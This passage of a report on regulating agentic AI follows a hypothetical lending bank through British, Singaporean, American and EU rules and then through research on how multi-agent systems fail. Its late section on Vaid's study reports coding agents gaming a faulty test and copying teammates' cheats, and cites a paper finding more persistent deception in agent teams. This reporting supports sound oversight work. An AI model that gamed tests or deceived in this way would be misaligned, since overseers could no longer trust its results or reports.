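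The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. If the lending bank received an application from an agent acting for the applicant, it would need a way to recognise the agent, establish what the applicant had consented to and know what the agent could agree to on her behalf. Albu reports that if the agent also instructs payments, the bank should consider whether to accept them and who would be liable if one went wrong.

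Adding a component can determine whether the FCA regulates a technology company. An app that only shows people their bank balances and compares loans may need no authorisation. If the developer adds a tool that applies for a loan, the company may become a credit broker, which needs authorisation. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes the same progression from presenting information to regulated activity as companies extend existing products. Calling itself a technology provider would not exempt the company, and the FCA says it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

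A month earlier, the FCA had begun to show how it interprets its rules. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), first published on 19 October and updated on 1 December, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from its supervision, its contact with industry and its testing programmes for firms. These cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. In *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reported on 30 November that the FCA also wanted clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

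Examples are useful because, as LawFuel reports, firms had struggled to apply general duties to new situations. The examples do not create new obligations, but a firm whose practice resembles one of the poor examples will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA detected at more than 200 firms.

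Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, has separate guidance on model risk. Its 2023 principles, SS1/23, apply to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles define a model much as SR 11-7 did, but include methods with qualitative outputs. A language model's summary of a loan file could therefore count as a model's output at a large British bank, while the American guidance excludes it.

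### Singapore's two approaches

The IMDA framework for agentic AI, dated January 2026, is voluntary and applies to any industry. It gives advice in four areas: limiting risks before deployment, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. IMDA expects to revise the framework and invites feedback and case studies, so a firm that relies on it should record which version it followed.

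IMDA pays more attention to the parts of an agent than the American and British authorities do. It describes the model, instructions, memory, planning and tools separately, and considers what can go wrong in each. It also recommends testing agents individually and together, because agents that work well alone may behave differently when they pass work to each other. For the lending bank, that would mean testing the drafting agent, then the checking agent, then the two together on applications with known faults.

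Under the framework, managers, developers, security staff and users should also each know what they are responsible for, and contracts with model and tool suppliers should make the suppliers' obligations clear. IMDA accepts human approval as a control only if it works in practice, and advises firms to check whether reviewers are still catching errors. If an officer approved every letter within four seconds, the bank would have little evidence of oversight.

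The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, with a twelve-month transition period after the final guidelines are issued. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026. The terms described here come from the consultation, so a bank in Singapore should check them against any final text before planning its timetable.

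The proposed MAS guidelines cover all financial institutions and explicitly include AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, systems or models. Firms would also need controls over the whole life of a system, covering areas such as data, fairness, human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and changes after launch. MAS guidelines are not law and carry no penalties of their own. But MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses that firm's risk, so they have more weight than IMDA's voluntary advice.

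MAS proposed that firms rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Unlike the OCC's principle, this would count complexity even if the consequences stayed the same. A rating that rises with complexity could discourage the lending bank from adding a checking agent that catches mistakes, while a rating based mainly on consequences could miss new faults that arise between the drafter and the checker. A sensible validator would ask how the added agent changes the chance of a wrong decision, which neither rating measures directly.

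### Medical software in the United States

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Since 2016 it has exempted some software that supports health professionals. Exempt software may analyse medical information and recommend a treatment, but it may not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

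This exemption covers only software that makes recommendations to a professional, who then decides how to treat the patient. A hospital system that reads a patient's notes and suggests two drugs to a doctor, with its reasons, may fall outside device law. If the developer adds a tool that changes the dose on an infusion pump, that function is a medical device because it does more than support the doctor's decision. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption either.

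The FDA looks at the functions within a product separately. An agent may schedule appointments, which device law does not cover, and also control a medical pump, which it does cover. The maker must then consider whether the scheduling function could affect the pump function, for example by mixing up two patients. For many devices, the FDA reviews evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale, and it can at the same time approve a plan for certain later changes. Makers of connected devices must also plan how to handle security flaws and give the FDA a list of the software components. The financial regulators recommend such a list but do not require it.

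### How the expectations compare

The table leaves out the April 2026 model-risk guidance because that guidance excludes agents. In the other regimes, duties usually depend on what the system is used for or the function it serves. A component matters because adding it can change the system's use.

| Regulator | Legal force | Unit regulated | Testing | Security | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
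| OCC, United States | None from the framework; banking and credit laws still bind | Use | Rigour and independence may depend on how much the use matters | Permissions and tools may count as part of what an attacker can exploit | Ease of explanation may affect the risk class; credit law requires reasons for refusals |
| FCA, Britain | Binding existing duties; examples show how to apply them | Use: the regulated activity | Firms show that they understand autonomy, risks and controls, including under stress | Resilience of the firm's own systems and its partners' | Customers get the information they need and understand what authority they have given an agent |
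| IMDA, Singapore | Voluntary | System, with separate attention to components | Test task completion, rule-following and tool use; test agents alone and together | Limit each agent's access and give it an identity | Tell users what the agent can do and who is responsible |
| MAS, Singapore (as proposed) | Not law, but can affect supervision | Use, system or model | Evaluate before launch and monitor afterwards, in proportion to risk | Technology and cybersecurity controls throughout the system's life | In proportion to the effect on customers and the firm's risk |
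| FDA, United States | Binding | Use: each software function and its intended purpose | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, often before sale | For connected devices, a plan for security flaws and a list of software parts | Decision support is exempt only if a professional can review its basis |

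## When does adding a component require new approval, and who becomes responsible?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". In this assessment, the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, documentation, oversight and accuracy. A bank assesses its own credit system, so new approval means that its own staff repeat the assessment and sign a new declaration. Makers of medical software usually need an outside body to agree as well.

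### The test for a substantial modification

The AI Act defines "substantial modification" in Article 3(23), which the European Commission reproduces on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* page. The definition covers only changes made after a system is on the market or in use. A change is not substantial if the provider foresaw or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. Any other change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

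The first step gives the provider a good deal of control over the outcome. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice, since a provider that covers more changes at the start has fewer to reassess later. It is less clear how precisely the provider must describe those changes. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4), on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43* page, requires the provider to have determined the changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Swapping in a new model is not learning in this sense, so a bank doing that would rely on the words "foreseen or planned", which don't specify how detailed the description must be.

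The second step is vaguer still, because almost anything could "affect" compliance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* page gives a change of software architecture as an example, which, read literally, includes every added component. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, has a narrower test for software. A change counts if it alters the product's functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, and also changes the type of hazard or raises the level of risk. CERRE suggests the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees the Act, should look for new functions that bring new or greater risks, and for significant shifts in performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. The AI Office was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

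After a substantial modification, the law treats the system as new. But as CERRE notes, the Blue Guide lets a manufacturer keep the tests and documents for aspects that the change does not affect. For an agent system, it is difficult to show which aspects those are.

### Four changes to the lending system

Suppose that in 2028 the bank has assessed a version of the lending system with retrieval, a planner and the credit bureau lookup, and that an officer makes every decision. The bank then considers four changes, none of which it mentioned in the assessment.

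| Change | Does it affect compliance? | Does it alter the purpose? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Possibly, through accuracy or bias | No | Depends on the test results |
| New read-only lookup | Depends on the data it brings in | No | Substantial if the data influences the evaluation |
| Letter tool that works unattended | Yes, through human oversight | Arguably | Substantial |
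| Memory that builds up notes | Possibly, but the effect is hard to detect | Not at first | Unclear without good records |

The bank could have avoided most of the uncertainty about the new model by planning for it. Its initial assessment could have stated that it would adopt newer versions from the same developer if they omitted a debt in at most one file in 500 and did not widen the differences between groups of applicants. The second condition matters because the average result can improve while results for one group get worse. A version that met both conditions would then be a planned change. Without such a plan, it is unclear whether even a better model needs new approval. CERRE discusses a vendor that replaces the model in a hiring system and significantly changes its accuracy, and concludes that the need for new approval depends on what the first assessment anticipated.

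A read-only lookup cannot change other systems, but it can still affect an applicant. Adding a lookup that confirms a postcode exists probably does not affect compliance, but one that returns average repayment rates for the postcode gives the model a new reason to rate an applicant lower, and may disadvantage an ethnic group concentrated there. Nannini and colleagues regard an agent's choice among tools in a documented catalogue as anticipated behaviour if the provider has tested it and assessed the risks. A newly added tool does not meet that condition, because nobody has tested the agent with it.

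Adding the letter tool may be a substantial modification even if the system's risk class stays the same. The tool changes little if the officer still decides and presses a button to send the letter. But if the system decides and sends the letter unattended, the oversight that the bank described in its assessment no longer exists. The system's purpose has arguably changed too, from advising on credit to deciding on it. CERRE finds the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one listed use, as it does here, but the bank need not resolve this because the loss of oversight is enough to make the change a substantial modification.

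The bank can assess a memory component before release like any other addition. But a note stored later, such as the one about taxi drivers, can change how the system describes applicants without a new release to prompt the bank to go through the three steps. Recital 128 describes continued learning as automatic adaptation in how a system carries out its functions, which seems to fit stored notes even though the model's trained parameters stay the same. On that reading, the bank can use Article 43(4) only if it fixed limits beforehand. It might, for example, allow notes about document formats and forbid generalisations about applicants, such as the taxi-driver note.

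Some changes involve no new component. In another of CERRE's examples, a personnel department uses settings that the vendor provides to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for a shortlist. The risk may shift even though the code and training data stay the same. A provider could also make twenty small changes that each pass the test but together produce a system that nobody assessed. CERRE suggests periodic reviews of accumulated changes as a possible remedy, but recommends that routine updates stay outside the rule. Companies that update software often would benefit from that exclusion, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series. The case for periodic reviews is strong, particularly for agents, whose parts tend to change on different schedules.

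Systems that entered service before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, which the Act's recitals treat as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A bank with an exempt system may never have made an initial assessment, in which case it cannot argue that it foresaw the change in that assessment.

### Can an agent that drifts comply at all?

Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent with untraceable behavioural drift cannot meet the Act's essential requirements. A provider has to show that its system behaves within the limits it assessed, and keep checking this after release. But an agent's behaviour varies randomly from run to run, and may also drift as memory accumulates or as the agent finds new ways to combine its tools. Without the information needed to replay a run, the provider cannot tell random variation from drift. It then cannot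 tell whether the system is still within its limits, so it cannot show that the system meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring.

Suppose the lending system recommends refusing 40 of 200 taxi drivers in January and 52 of 200 in March. The rate rises from 20% to 26%, but if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the bank saved a copy of the system's memory from each month, it can run the March applications several times with each copy and see whether the newer notes lead to more refusals. Without those copies, it cannot separate the effect of the notes from chance or from a change in who applied.

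Nannini and colleagues also see a mismatch between drift and EU product law in general, which they call the deepest structural tension in the current rules. The Blue Guide's test suits a software update, which happens on a particular date and produces a version that somebody then supplies. Drift has no such date, and an installed copy may start to behave differently without anyone supplying it again.

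A provider can set limits on changes in advance, as Article 43(4) allows for learning systems. This works if the limits are specific enough to test. A statement that "the system will improve with experience" sets no limits. The bank can check the system against a list of what notes may contain, how long they last and how far refusal rates may move.

The bank could also freeze the system by keeping the same model version, instructions and tools, and either wiping the memory after each application or making it read-only until the next tested release. This largely removes the drift caused by memory, but also most of memory's benefit. The freeze also depends on suppliers. If the developer hosts the model and retires old versions after a year, the bank can keep the system frozen for a year at most.

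A third option is to let the system adapt and re-test it when monitoring shows a change. The bank would set a threshold, such as a five-point change in the refusal rate for any large occupation, and suspend the memory whenever the system crossed it. However, monitoring detects changes only in what the bank chose to measure, and only after they have affected some applicants. For example, a bank that tracks refusals by age and sex might never notice a change in refusals among taxi drivers.

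Nannini and colleagues accept most of this. At a minimum, they call for regular snapshots of the tools, memory and rules, monitoring against the assessed baseline, automatic drift detection, and a written procedure for deciding when a change has become substantial. Their argument therefore rules out only agents whose providers keep no such records. They are more pessimistic about testing, and say that no validated instruments for evaluating drift across several agents have yet been published. But they cite a study by Rath that describes three kinds of drift in such systems and proposes an index to measure them, which suggests that the tools exist but are immature.

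The conclusion is sound for a system like the bank's memory store without snapshots, but the claim that it states current law needs correcting. The paper dates from April 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to apply that August. The Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for lending systems, so a bank has about a year to start saving snapshots of its memory store.

### Changes approved in advance

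American medical device law has a more developed way of fixing limits in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans, and in December 2024 the agency published its final guidance for AI software.

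A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, which the FDA wants to be few, specific and possible to verify. The second is a protocol covering the data, any retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes affect one another. For example, the maker of software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it on more scans or extend it to another manufacturer's scanners. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

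A plan could probably cover some new tools. Suppose an agent helps doctors choose antibiotics, and its maker expects to connect it to a second laboratory's results within a year. As with adding a scanner, the maker can name the source, specify the format, and test in advance whether recommendations stay accurate when results are missing or conflicting. A tool that orders the drug is much harder to include, because a planned change has to keep the device within its intended use, and starting treatment is a different use from advising a doctor. A plan to connect "any useful tool", or to let the agent find its own tools while running, would fail because nobody can write a test for a tool that nobody has identified.

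A European bank could borrow this format for its initial assessment. It would list the lookups it expects to add and set a test for each, so that it could later show it had foreseen them. The main difference is that the FDA reads the American plan before the maker uses it, whereas the bank would write and accept its own plan, and a supervisor might not read it until something had gone wrong.

Even a good change plan can miss effects outside the product. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth manages beds, partly using the ward system's output. The first vendor updates its model under an existing change plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update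 is probably not a substantial modification on its own. But the other vendors validated their systems on the old scores, so the ward alarm may get worse even though its own software hasn't changed. The lending bank faces the same risk if the credit bureau recalibrates its score. CERRE finds it unclear how the substantial modification rule applies here, or who is responsible. In practice the hospital is best placed to notice the problem, since only it can see all four systems.

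### How a customer becomes a provider

The lending bank built its own system and was its provider from the start. Many firms buy a finished system and have the lighter duties of a deployer. Under Article 25 as amended in July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*), such a firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The same applies to an integrator, a company that assembles other firms' products for a client.

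So a small lender that buys a credit assistant and lets it send refusals unattended could take on the provider's full duties by changing one setting. It would need technical documentation for a system it did not build. The original vendor is no longer the provider of that system but must help the lender. Since July, the law has specified that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A vendor is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A lender that builds a credit tool on a general-purpose agent should check for such a clause first, because it could end up with all of a provider's obligations and no right to the vendor's documents.

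A system's purpose may also change without anyone deciding to change it. In CERRE's example, a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and the personnel department gradually starts using it to compare job candidates. CERRE considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. It sees even more doubt when an agent takes up a high-risk task on its own while pursuing a broader goal, because Article 25 assumes that somebody changed the purpose. A firm can reduce the uncertainty by blocking such uses technically and checking traces for tasks that nobody authorised, but these steps do not settle who is responsible if an agent takes up such a task anyway.

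### Contracts with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or other part, setting out the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that this applies to any third party whose product goes into the system, including companies that never thought of themselves as AI suppliers. For the lending bank, the suppliers are the model developer, the credit bureau and probably the company that hosts the document store.

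The agreement is the bank's best chance to make later changes manageable. It might give the bank 90 days' notice of a new model version, the option to keep the old one during testing, and a warning before the bureau recalibrates its score. The Act requires none of these terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract templates, but a large model developer has little reason to negotiate with a small bank.

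The supplier-agreement duty does not cover free and open-source tools and components that a supplier makes available to the public, unless they are general-purpose models. If the bank uses an open-source orchestrator, nobody owes it an agreement, and the bank has to examine the software itself. The European Parliament and Council also added breaches of the cooperation and supplier-agreement duties to the list of infringements that can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 25 starts to apply at the same time as the other high-risk duties.

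Since January 2025, DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, has required banks to record, test, assess and approve all changes to their technology systems, whether or not the changes would count as substantial under the AI Act. A new model version, a lookup and the letter tool all need this internal approval. The taxi-driver note would not go through this control either, because the system writes it without submitting a change request.

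Under DORA, the bank stays fully responsible when a supplier runs part of the system. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, which must cover, among other things, data location, help during incidents and the right to terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving it. Nannini and colleagues note that a company selling an agent to a bank may itself count as a technology supplier under DORA, and that the European financial supervisors directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. The supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025.

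### Liability for damage

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control, so a vendor that sends its customers a faulty model version could not defend itself by showing that the product was sound when sold.

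According to Nannini and colleagues, a breach of the AI Act's accuracy requirement would be strong evidence of a defect. Their example, in which a financial agent recommends a sale based on stale data and the client loses money, is less convincing. They expect strict liability, but the directive compensates death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, not purely financial loss. Discrimination alone does not create liability under it either, so a wrongly refused borrower would have to rely on other law, such as consumer credit, data protection or equality rules. The directive matters much more to the maker of an agent that controls an infusion pump, where a wrong tool call can injure a patient.

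### What suppliers disclose

A firm that may have to answer for other companies' components will want to see their test results, but suppliers publish few. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) compiled the first public database of deployed agent systems from published information and correspondence with developers. It found ample information about capabilities and uses, but little about safety or risk management.

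The most recent edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 highly agentic and widely used products and records six categories of information, including evaluation and safety. Smith, who co-wrote the paper by Nannini and colleagues, says in his short version of it that this edition found that fewer than 20% of developers disclose a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% report an external safety evaluation. These percentages may come from the earlier edition, so a bank should not treat them as current figures for the 30 products. Because the index favours widely used products, it may also not include a specialist lending or medical agent.

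Both editions depend heavily on what developers choose to publish, so a missing result does not prove that nobody ran the test. A bank can ask for unpublished results, and has the most leverage before it signs the contract. It should ask which version the supplier tested and which tools were connected at the time, because a test of the model alone reveals little about the agent the bank is buying.

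## Why can well-tested parts make an unreliable system?

A supplier's test result covers one part, but an applicant depends on the whole run. The simplest way to estimate a run's reliability is to multiply the reliabilities of its steps. If a run has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the run succeeds with probability pⁿ. Suppose the lending system takes 20 steps to read the payslips, query the bureau, find the policy and draft a decision. If each step works 99% of the time, the whole run works about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Almost one application in five would contain an error, even though every part had passed its test at 99%. For the whole run to reach 99%, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

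### Where multiplication misleads

The calculation assumes that a failed step stays failed, but an agent can often notice a failure and try again. Suppose the software detects nine failures in ten and repeats each of those steps once. The failure rate of each step drops from 1% to about 0.11%, and the reliability of the run rises from 82% to about 98%. Retrying only helps with failures that the software can detect and that a second attempt might avoid. A malformed request to the credit bureau returns an error, so the system can correct and resend it. But if a search returns an expired policy document, there is no error to detect, and a second search would find the same document.

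Failures also tend to occur together. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more mistakes when its input contains its own earlier ones. Based on a reading of failed runs on three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the paper estimates that roughly 20% of the failures on general assistant questions fitted this pattern, along with 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in a simulated household. It acknowledges that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

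*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline, not an established law. Runs seem either to go well or to go badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what makes one go wrong.

When failures cluster on particular customers, the share of runs without errors can rise even though those customers get bad results. Suppose one applicant in 20 submits payslips in a format that the system reads poorly, so that each of the 20 steps fails 20% of the time for that applicant and never fails for anyone else. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time. About 95% of runs are free of errors, compared with 82% if failures were independent, but nearly every applicant with the unusual payslips gets a faulty file, with four errors on average. If those applicants are mostly recent immigrants, the bank has a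 discrimination problem that the 99% average doesn't show.

### Pairs and combinations

Multiplying reliabilities also assumes that each step's reliability is fixed, when it can depend on what the other parts do. The bank's model and its six planned additions make seven components, which form 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 pairs. Adding the orchestrator and the guardrail brings the total to nine components and 36 pairs. Each new component adds as many pairs as there were components before it. The number of possible configurations grows even faster. If each component can run in an old or a new version, seven components have 2⁷ = 128 configurations, and every further component doubles that number.

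Most pairs are probably harmless. The bureau lookup and the letter tool, for example, exchange no data. But the bank can't find the harmful ones from a diagram of the system's connections, because retrieved passages, credit reports and stored notes all enter the same model input. A long credit report might cause the model to overlook a policy passage, even though no software connects the bureau to the document store.

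In 2015, machine-learning engineers described a similar problem as "changing anything changes everything". They were referring to models that learn how much weight to give each input. If a bank adds postcodes to a credit scorecard and retrains it, the weights on income and debt may change too. The lending system's language model is not retrained, but adding something to its input can have a similar effect.

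### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same, so that differences would come from how the agents were organised. They tested four kinds of team:

- Independent: agents work separately, and software joins their answers without comparing them.
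- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised: agents debate as equals.
- Hybrid: agents have an orchestrator but also message one another directly.

The results depended heavily on the task. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as +81%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Worst and best change reported for teams |
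|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, separate agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each move depended on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, then used much of its budget on messages about work that was barely necessary. The bank has both kinds of task. Separate agents could read the payslips, the credit report and the lending policy at the same time, but the decision has to wait for all three.

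Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%, so the number of agents alone predicts little. The best predictor was how well a single agent did. Extra agents tended to help when it succeeded less than about 45% of the time and to hurt when it succeeded more often. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes this as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

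Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are trace-based estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed.

### A test with customers

None of these tasks involved a customer. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on airline, retail and telecom customer service, with another model playing the customer. Four of their six models were newer than those in the original study, though all six were small or mid-sized. Their team resembled the lending system more closely than a team playing Minecraft does. It had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent with sole access to tools, and a policy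 adviser.

Over about 7,950 simulated conversations, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and industry, and about equally well in the other. In the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 percentage points lower than the single agent. It scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a gain. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 91% of telecom tasks as a single agent and 11% as a team.

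A design flaw made these losses larger. The orchestrator planned without seeing the tool definitions, which only the database agent had. The orchestrator gave 2,744 orders to change a record, and the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that did not exist and 19% used the wrong field names, which the database agent corrected. It refused or diverted 41%. Showing the orchestrator the definitions raised the share carried out exactly to 72% in a trial of 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with this change.

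The teams also had a spending limit, and many conversations ended when they reached it. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while producing 5.5 times as much text.

These results are therefore strong evidence that testing each part separately is not enough, though only weak evidence against well-built teams. The same model filled every role and did well when it worked alone. A tester could have found the orchestrator's plans sensible and the database agent's tool calls correct, and still missed that the two did not fit together. The team also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. More conversations ended with nothing done, which in lending would mean applicants waiting for a decision.

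Other experiments with newer tasks had similar results. *CooperBench* (2026) gives two coding agents separate features to build in the same program, and counts a success only if both features work and the changes are compatible. Its first author, Hao Zhu, concludes in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that "a single model is better than two agents sharing the work". *The Collaboration Gap*, from Microsoft Research, tested 32 models on mazes, alone and in pairs, and found that models that did well alone often did not do well with a partner.

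### Fourteen kinds of failure

Success rates do not show where a run went wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read the traces of failed runs from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. In the April 2025 version, which drew on more than 200 traces, they attributed 41.8% of failures, such as an agent repeating finished steps, to the system's specification and design. Another 36.9% arose between agents, for example when one ignored or withheld information that another needed.

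The remaining 21.3% were failures of verification. Agents assigned to check the work often did so superficially, for instance by confirming that a program compiled without checking that it worked correctly. An orchestrator in the bank would make this kind of mistake if it accepted a file whose income check never ran.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the final dataset has more than 1,600 traces, and points out that a system's specification alone is not enough to tell which of the 14 failures it is most likely to have. The bank could use the list to decide what to look for in its own traces, but it would still have to run the assembled system to produce those traces. It should not expect the same percentages, because Cemri and colleagues studied particular frameworks and models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.

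### How one accepted cheat spreads

In most of these cases, agents tried to do the task and failed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, instead studied whether agents learn to break rules from one another. He ran 17 preregistered experiments, with plans fixed in advance, on about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program and received tests to check it, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, while a dishonest one could break its instructions and write code that produced the answer the faulty test expected.

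When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' work, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in each case.

One sentence in the instructions also had a large effect. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests was accepted. When he removed it, 4 of 68 team members cheated. When he gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

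In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. The cheats they saw were almost always labelled "rejected". Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that they can also learn a working method from any cheat they see. The results with rejected cheats suggest that the method matters even without permission.

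A checking agent at the bank could therefore reject a bad draft and still leave it where later runs can read it. Memory would make this more likely. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Starting each application in a new conversation and keeping rejected drafts out of the shared record would therefore probably remove much of the effect.

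Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest solution could pass. A lending system could produce a similar situation. If a guardrail requires payslips from every applicant, no honest file from a self-employed person can pass, and an agent might learn to label a bank statement as a payslip. Nobody has shown that agents do this in lending, but the bank can easily test for it by putting one such file in the record.

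There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond coding. *When Agents Collude* (2026) compared teams with single agents across seven models and found more persistent deception in teams under every combination of instructions and pressure it tested.

### Better models and better coordination

Better models make many of these failures rarer. If each of 20 steps works 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the run succeeds 98% of the time instead of 82%. Some models also resist bad examples. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. But he tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A bank would have to test its chosen model in the setting where it plans to use it.

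More capable models do not always cooperate better. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a setting in which agents lost nothing by helping one another and were explicitly told to do so. Capability did not predict cooperation across the eight models tested, and OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible group result. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, argues that larger models make single steps more accurate but do not by themselves prevent errors from compounding. The paper found that long tasks had to be divided into parts to keep performance stable.

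Central coordination also helps in some respects. In the study by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 37.0% for independent teams and 46.6% for single agents. The orchestrator reduced a common fault, agents leaving out information established earlier, from at least 15.8% to 8.3%. It also introduced coordination failures, which a single agent cannot have, in 1.8% of cases. The rate was 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have more routes for messages.

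But an orchestrator does not guarantee a good result, since Yang and Shi's team had one too. How it divides the work seems to matter more. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that design agent teams automatically. The teams cost up to ten times as much as asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer, yet they mostly performed worse. They did better only on very hard mathematics with strong models. The researchers then designed a team by hand for a financial task. Ordinary code divided the work and made the final comparison, while agents extracted and calculated the figures. This team was more accurate and cost less than the automatically designed ones.

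Code that always assigns work the same way also removes one source of variation, which strengthens the case for building the lending system as a workflow. A separate planner may become less useful as models improve. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that adding one helped weaker models modestly, but the benefit did not grow with stronger models.

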